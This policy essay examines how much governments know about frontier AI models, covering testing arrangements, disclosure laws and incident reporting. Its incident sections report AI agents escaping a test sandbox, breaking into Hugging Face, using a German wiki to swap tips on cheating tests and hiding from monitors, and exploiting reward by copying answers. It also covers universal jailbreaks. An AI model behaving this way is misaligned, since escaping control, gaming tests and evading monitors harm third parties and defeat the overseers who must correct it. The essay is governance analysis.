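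The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, an official told Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The administration has kept the text secret, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that firms outside the briefings will stay away because they know too little about it. The review covers only closed models, which developers keep under their own control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside it. This is an odd exemption, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. (Officials can test one freely once it is out, like everyone else, but by then the test can't inform a decision about releasing it.)

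Critics also object to how the NSA makes its decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) complains that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret benchmark with the EU's published criteria. A European developer can use those criteria to work out which rules apply to its model, whereas an American one has to ask.

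The benchmark's narrowness is a bigger problem for judging catastrophic risk than its secrecy, because it measures only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, deceived its developers, or sped up AI research beyond their ability to supervise it. Biden's order had named biology and evasion of control among the dangers, and the Congressional Research Service describes the change as part of a wider shift from AI safety to AI security.

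Hacking is still a sensible thing to measure. A model that is good at it is better able to escape from its developer, as the events of July suggested. Strong models also tend to be strong at many things, so most of the leading closed models may pass the threshold. Once agencies have a model, they can test it for other dangers, but the order does not require them to. It guarantees specific knowledge of only one kind of capability, and only for developers who take part.

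It guarantees very little about internal deployment. A developer may bring in a model that is still under development, but the 30-day period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it doesn't apply if a company keeps its best model for its own engineers.

### Testing by agreement

Older testing arrangements are broader. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had another name under Biden. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

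According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the evaluators can examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and can bring in specialists from other agencies. Developers often give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. With the usual safeguards in place, a model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and testers would learn little about whether it could. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

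That last detail is the best evidence that any Western government sees models while they are still inside companies, but the access it shows is limited. The agreements let officials evaluate a model, not inspect how the company uses it, and the developer may already be using it internally to write code or run experiments. The Congressional Research Service notes that the older agreements also left out some frontier companies and gave the public no right to see the results. Companies that don't take part face no stated penalty. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil report in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that the details of the May announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

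Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up after Bletchley, does similar work and publishes more of it, but it has no legal power to make companies submit their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (9 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI from then on.

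A fortnight later those fears looked justified. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to undergo an American review before the British institute tested them. The stated purpose was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In October, the Daily Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) relayed this report without comment from Trump's representatives or either company.

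So British officials seem to have their access back. But the episode showed that they depend on the goodwill of both foreign companies and those companies' own government. Without that government's goodwill, even a willing developer may withhold a model from them. Most other governments have less access than Britain does.

### What the testers have found

Testers in both countries have learned a good deal. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading models. Models completed about a tenth of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. They had also overtaken specialists with doctorates at troubleshooting biology lab experiments. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

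The institute also tested safeguards. In every system, it found at least one universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's refusals across a range of harmful requests. However, the time its experts needed to break the biological safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A policymaker could use these figures, which show that a developer can greatly improve its safeguards when it tries, but that experts can still break the improved ones in hours.

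In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking skill. The testers asked it to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated company had no staff defending it, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against well-defended targets.

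In 2025 American government testers at CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, its tool for carrying out tasks online. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of any system the agent could reach in that session. The attack worked about half the time in tests, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day of hearing about them. CAISI also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without permission because their weights were public. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

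This is specific knowledge. These two governments' testers run their own experiments, so the UN panel is too pessimistic about them when it says that government experts mainly see what developers choose to show them. The panel's remark probably holds for most other governments.

The testers know most about models' capabilities and, to a lesser extent, their safeguards. They have not published a probability that any model will cause a catastrophe. Their results describe the version they received, and the developer may later train the model further or connect it to tools the testers never had.

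### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was a restricted version of Mythos 5, which only selected companies could use. A source told Axios that Anthropic had finished pre-release testing with the government and that officials had approved the release. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. They cited a national security threat but did not describe it.

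Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then sent a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak that would help hackers, but it thought the danger was small because other public models could already help them as much.

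If the source was right, officials did not learn from the pre-release tests about the jailbreak that alarmed them three days later. The testers may have missed it, or they may have found it and judged it minor, and someone more senior disagreed. Either way, the approval was based on less information than the government soon wanted. This account comes from a single anonymous source who was apparently sympathetic to Anthropic, so it is limited evidence, but it would not be surprising if a short test missed something that thousands of users could find in three days.

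The recall also bears on the developers' second premise, that officials can stop them. Officials halted two products in an afternoon. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) concluded that the administration was creating the kind of licensing regime its own order had disclaimed. Because the letter applied to foreign staff, it also restricted use inside the company, which none of the testing arrangements do.

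Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Anthropic brought Mythos 5 back online for limited use after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised its progress with the government, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

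After June, a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing has to consider what officials might do with the results. It may cooperate fully, since cooperation got Mythos back, or it may show officials as little as it can. When testing is voluntary, officials cannot tell which of these a company has chosen.

### Reports after something goes wrong

In October 2026 the Trump administration came close to creating its own reporting duty. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had filled in a public web form and submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. The next day the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that every developer must report and remedy such incidents. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step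 (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*), but it named no penalty or means of enforcement.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over developers. The demand reaches internal deployment most directly, because the case that prompted it involved a testing model. But officials heard about the May application five months late, from the company responsible for it. A duty to report works only as well as the developer's own monitoring, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

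*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is in charge of building the reporting system, which is not yet finished. When the task force first met, on 15 October, it gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new rules, but it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects.

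*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, is voluntary. At first it set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to appoint an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The auditors might learn a great deal about internal deployment, but the accord assigns no public authority to receive their reports, so officials will see what the companies decide to pass on.

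The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring developers to tell the government how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026). If a model is doing much of the research on its successor, its most consequential use takes place entirely inside the company, and no federal rule requires regular reports about that use.

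### What the law compels in Europe

The EU has the strongest legal powers to obtain information. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Because companies plan large training runs far in advance, the Commission can learn of a model before it is finished.

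Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice then send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, around the time of release. The report contains the developer's tests, its risk analysis and, unusually, its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Officials can say so if they find the reasoning poor. Signatories also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

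Meta refused to sign the code, but the AI Office can demand documents from any developer that the Act covers. If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model itself and may ask for the source code. A company that refuses or gives false answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ultimately order a model off the European market. It has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge them by.

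On paper, then, European officials can get specific knowledge of every leading model on sale in the EU, and across a wider range of dangers than the NSA measures. They have much less power over models that are not on sale. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others. A developer that uses its best model only internally can therefore argue that it has no obligations under the Act for that model. But signatories to the code promise to assess risk throughout a model's life, starting in training, so officials should learn something about what happened before release from the report on a released model.

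### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the most explicit rule on internal deployment is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model when they release it. Every three months, or on another schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

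The developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, and the law gives the office no power to test the model. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't judge how informative they are. Still, an official in Sacramento has a legal right to a developer's written view of the dangers of models it hasn't released, and nobody in Washington regularly receives such a document.

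California's developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, undermines the developer's controls, and materially increases catastrophic risk. The 20 visa applications would probably not have qualified. A developer would not have to report a model that broke out of its systems and attacked other companies, provided that nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the developer in the process. Each violation of the law can cost a company up to $1 million.

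New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. Developers will report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising large companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first American state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its records, which an official reading a summary can't do. But the first audits are more than a year away, and by then the models will be very different from today's.

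### China's filing rules

Chinese officials review every important chatbot before its public release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the company submits documents on its training data, its safety measures and its results on a large bank of test questions, and officials may question the model themselves. A company can't lawfully launch the service without completing these steps, and regulators can suspend the service if it does. Several hundred services have been through the process.

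The resulting knowledge is specific to each model, but most of it concerns other dangers. The standard tests cover politically forbidden content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. A model could pass all of them and still be able to help make a biological weapon. The tests also don't cover loss of control, despite the warnings about it in China's own AI Safety Governance Framework. The rules expressly exclude generative AI that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they don't apply to internal deployment. Chinese officials may well have informal access to companies that goes far beyond the filings, but there is little public evidence either way.

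| Channel | Who discloses what | To whom and when | If the developer does not | Kind of knowledge | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Companies training the largest models: plans, security, red-team results | Commerce, from training onwards | A small fine or prosecution under the Defense Production Act | Specific, from the developer's own tests | Yes |
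| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Developers of closed models, if they choose: access to the model | NSA and other agencies, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No penalty in the order | Specific, for hacking only | Only if the developer offers |
| US testing agreements (since 2024) | Five named companies: models, often without safeguards | CAISI, before and after release | No stated penalty | Specific | Some unreleased models, but not how companies use them |
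| UK AI Security Institute | Developers, if they choose: models | The institute, usually before release | No penalty | Specific | Only if the developer offers |
| US incident demand (October 2026) | All AI companies: incidents involving their models | The White House task force, promptly | No stated penalty | Specific, after the event | Yes |
| US voluntary accord (September 2026) | Six companies: internal controls and audits | Their own boards; no public authority | No penalty | None guaranteed to officials | Possibly, through auditors |
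| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models on the EU market: notices, risk reports, documents on demand | The AI Office, from before release | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; removal from the market | Specific | Weakly |
| California SB 53 | Large developers: frameworks, model reports, incidents, summaries on internal use | The public and the Office of Emergency Services, at release and about every three months | Up to $1 million per violation | Specific but summarised | Yes |
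| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers: frameworks and incidents | The public and the state's financial regulator, with incidents due within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Specific but summarised | Yes, for qualifying incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large developers: safety disclosures and annual independent audits | Audits begin in 2028 | Penalties under state law | Potentially specific | Depends on the audits |
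| China's filing rules | Providers of public chatbots: data, safeguards, test results | The Cyberspace Administration, before launch | The service cannot lawfully launch | Specific, mostly about content | No |

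## What do developers know that governments do not?

Most of those channels rely on developers to pass on what they already know. Developers could be withholding what their unreleased models can do, how they train them, how the models perform in safety tests, what has gone wrong, and what their staff disagree about or plan to do next. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and all of it is limited because outsiders can only cite information that has already come out.

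### Two appeals from 2024

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of leading developers, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held a good deal of nonpublic information about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak duties to share this with governments, and the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. They asked employers to stop forbidding criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. Ordinary whistleblower law helped them little because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

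The signatories had seen the information they were describing, so their letter is good evidence that a gap existed. They gave no examples, so it is hard to judge the gap's size from the letter. Confidentiality agreements would have made giving examples risky. Weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned, a practice the company then dropped.

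*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers should report and to whom. Some of the team worked at Google DeepMind, so the paper's account of an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" comes partly from a developer's own staff. Its example of the deficit's effects is the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not mention general-purpose models.

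Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues proposed, only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including the data and rewards a company uses to shape a model. Test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports. Companies would report near misses too. The main public database of AI incidents held more than 2,000 reports, but only of harm that had happened. No government publicly claims to receive everything the scheme covers.

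### What unreleased models can do

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, all with the same sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

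Until that day the public could not have known that such a model existed. US officials may have known, since OpenAI's testing agreement with CAISI covers unreleased models and neither side has to disclose which ones are tested. The manuscripts therefore prove that OpenAI knew much more than those who depend on public information, including most of the world's governments, but they prove less about what the US government knew.

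Developers can have a capability for many months before they release it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Altman said the company would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. OpenAI disclosed the capability, but a company that wanted to keep it secret could have done so.

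Researchers have worried about companies keeping their best models for internal use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned that developers could use their models to automate AI research, and that capabilities might then advance far beyond what outsiders could see. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. These concerns rested mostly on arguments about incentives until the summer of 2026, when an internal model broke into another company's systems.

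That model is the best example of what release-based oversight misses. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI described it as a research model about the same size as its commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it. OpenAI had never meant to release it, so government testing before release would never have covered it.

### What a delay costs

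Even officials who eventually see everything see it late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if officials' knowledge is *L* months old, the best model inside the company has a time horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as that of the best model they know about.

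The last column below starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon that METR found for public models on its newer tasks.

| Age of officials' information | Factor | Horizon of the newest model, if officials know a 27-hour one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | about 270 hours |

Officials who are a month behind have slightly dated information. Officials who are six months behind know about a model that can do about three days of a skilled person's work, while the company has one that can do two weeks' worth. California receives summaries of internal risk every three months by default, and Illinois will require an annual audit.

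This illustration assumes that the pace of progress is constant and is the same for unreleased models as for the ones METR measured. It also assumes that officials know the older model perfectly and the newer one not at all. If the doubling time were seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, a six-month delay would make the newer model's time horizon only 1.8 times the older one's. Time horizon also does not measure danger, so a model with three times the horizon is not necessarily three times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

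Officials can also use METR's trend line to guess roughly what they aren't seeing. This helps with capabilities that improve smoothly, but nobody could have learned from it in June 2026 that OpenAI's test agents had started leaving each other messages.

### How developers train and test

Companies probably guard their training methods most closely, for commercial reasons as much as any other. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the December 2025 edition, though this exaggerates the change because the researchers had made the questions harder. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies can answer the questions, though IBM has fewer frontier secrets to protect. Companies were especially secretive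 about their training data and computing power. The index covers only what companies publish, so a company with a low score could in principle be telling governments a great deal.

Details of training can matter for safety. After the summer's incident, OpenAI found that its agents had increasingly learned during one training run to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit. A government tester with access only to the finished model might have noticed the behavior, but not that the company was inadvertently teaching it.

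The gap in safety test results is narrower, at least for the American and British governments, whose testers run their own experiments. Governments have sometimes known more than the developer, as when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. But outside testers have been much less involved with the safeguards that companies apply internally. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in how OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents in July.

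### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in what it believed was a sealed environment. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them as many agents at once. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, found login credentials that people had carelessly left on the internet, and used them to break into Hugging Face, apparently because the test answers might be stored there. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

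The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another on an internal server and get onto the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI, in part |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and decide the test can continue | On-call staff at OpenAI |
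| 5–7 July | The server fails; OpenAI discovers that someone has taken it over, rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
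| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the warning signs of May and June | Everyone |

Law enforcement learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking spree only after the FBI had heard of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

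It isn't clear when the White House found out. On 23 July an official told Rozen, of Reuters, that Michael Kratsios had been briefed, but did not say when. Congress had to ask for a briefing, which the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee did in a letter on 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They also complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened.

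OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and the public the day after. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". But it took another five weeks to disclose that its staff had seen related behaviour in May and had let the test run on in June. In the last week of July, Altman was in Washington to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. As far as the public record goes, the officials he was lobbying knew about the breach but not about the missed warnings.

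No American law clearly required OpenAI to tell them about the breach. Arnold and Llerena concluded that even the three state laws on safety incidents arguably did not cover it, and that those laws require little more than a date and a short summary when they do apply. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's new framework for frontier models also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release.

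Outside investigators saw more than officials did, but OpenAI set the terms of their access. The company invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, to examine the models' behaviour. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), their review covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they had only a few days on site. The AI researcher David Krueger pointed out that such groups keep their access only as long as the company lets them, which gives them a reason to be polite.

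### The wiki and the other incidents

The breach became public because its victim had a security team, but a less visible incident took longer to come to light. For about two months in the spring and early summer of 2026, agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board, where they made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted directions to a backup. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective reconstructed this from the wiki's records. They found that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI, and inferred that the company had discovered it and shut the agents down.

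OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In July, OpenAI had told the public that it had found no other activity on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face breach. That statement may well have been true, since nobody broke into anything valuable, but few readers would have guessed from it that OpenAI's agents had filled a wiki with their notes.

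European officials seem to have got more information from OpenAI than American ones. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that the European Commission said on 7 September that it had received an incident report from the company, but would not say when. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. Even the European rules fit this kind of event badly. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (The Next Web) notes that a model misbehaving without a security breach or measurable harm does not clearly belong in any of the EU code's reporting categories.

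Fortune (2026) reported that researchers later traced what looked like OpenAI's agents to several other websites. OpenAI notified the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, of activity that had targeted one of its systems more than 16,000 times. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). In the weeks after the July breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. British government researchers did too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so at least one government has seen this behaviour first-hand.

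The evidence of a gap is thus strongest for incidents. A victim, a journalist, an outside researcher or the developer itself brought each known case to light, and nobody outside the companies can say what share of all incidents these cases represent. The cluster of disclosures in August suggests that at least some of these companies already had something to report, or found it quickly once they looked.

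### The UN panel's brief

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach. In the panel's summary of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long thought could together cause humans to lose control of an AI system: its goal differs from what people intended, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents it from doing so. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

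The panel offered two readings. The ordinary one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If that is right, a safeguard that works today may fail once agents can understand and plan around it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Because an agent's failure in one company can spread across borders, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

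*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the established remedy of holding companies liable. OpenAI's own account partly supports this argument, because a person on call looked at the alert in June and decided that the test could continue. The account also supports the panel, because nobody at OpenAI had intended to train agents to behave this way.

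The dispute affects which facts a government should ask for. If the problem was in the company, officials need to know about its alerts, staffing and decisions, and if it was in the model, they need the model's training history. Officials had none of this information in July.

### Disagreements and plans

The views of people inside the companies are harder to document. The employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki evidently disagreed with their executives about whether the public should know. When Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's long-term safety team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had been arguing with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time, and outsiders learned of it only because he left. Even directors can be uninformed. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023,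 later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

These accounts come from people who had fallen out with the company, and they concern only one developer. No index measures internal dissent. But if half of a company's safety staff think a model should not go ahead, that may be the most useful fact the company could give a government, and an official who reads only the company's conclusion will miss it.

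Companies are more open about their plans than one might expect. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was aiming for an AI system equivalent to a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Any official could have known these targets, but the company is much vaguer about the safety conditions under which it would abandon such a goal.

### What the developers publish

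Developers disclose a great deal, some of it unflattering. With each major model they publish a system card, often more than a hundred pages long, that covers the model's capabilities, safeguards and worst behaviour in tests. OpenAI reported that its Astra model's written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. A company determined to hide its problems would have left that out. Anthropic has also published risk reports, which use evidence to argue how likely a model is to sabotage its users, and has let METR review some of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses severe risks, including during development.

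METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public catalogue of cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. In 25 of them, the agent also did something deceptive. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is reassuring, but the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody caught.

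The most striking disclosures came at the end of 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI (November 2026) published its record of how well its base models predict unseen text, using the company's own code. The error in these predictions, called the loss, is one of the most basic measures of a model's quality. METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than over the previous four years. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan also published his company's figures, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

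Until then, companies had treated numbers like these as trade secrets. Their release weakens the claim that developers will never volunteer anything important. It also shows that the acceleration had been going on for most of a year before the public heard of it. OpenAI published the figures while proposing that labs agree on limits to capability. Such disclosures are voluntary, and a company can stop making them at any time.

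### What nobody knows

Disclosure can close a gap only if the developer has the information, and in July 2026 OpenAI largely did not. One of its teams had seen the agents' message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp its significance. A government that relies on a company's honest answers learns only what the people answering know. If the chemical company's night shift had noted a dangerous reading in the pressure log but nobody had told the plant manager, he would have sincerely told the council that week that all was well.

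OpenAI could have known sooner what its agents were doing. It has since estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time, it was using similar monitoring on its coding agents, but much less on research.

Developers cannot answer other questions from their logs, including how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he saw about a 25% chance of things going really, really badly. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's models, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, whereas Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with him and Bengio,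 dismisses such forecasts. These are personal judgements by people who have seen much of the same evidence. Officials with access to a developer's entire archive would learn many facts about its models, but they would still have to judge whether Hinton's or LeCun's view is more plausible.

In this situation an official cannot know the odds. The official can be informed only in the way a volunteer in a drug trial is, by knowing what the researchers know and what they don't. The reasons for the gaps also matter. A volunteer would have good reason to withdraw after learning that the researchers had skipped an available test because it would have delayed the trial. An official likewise needs to find out which unanswered questions about a model are beyond current science and which the company hasn't yet investigated.

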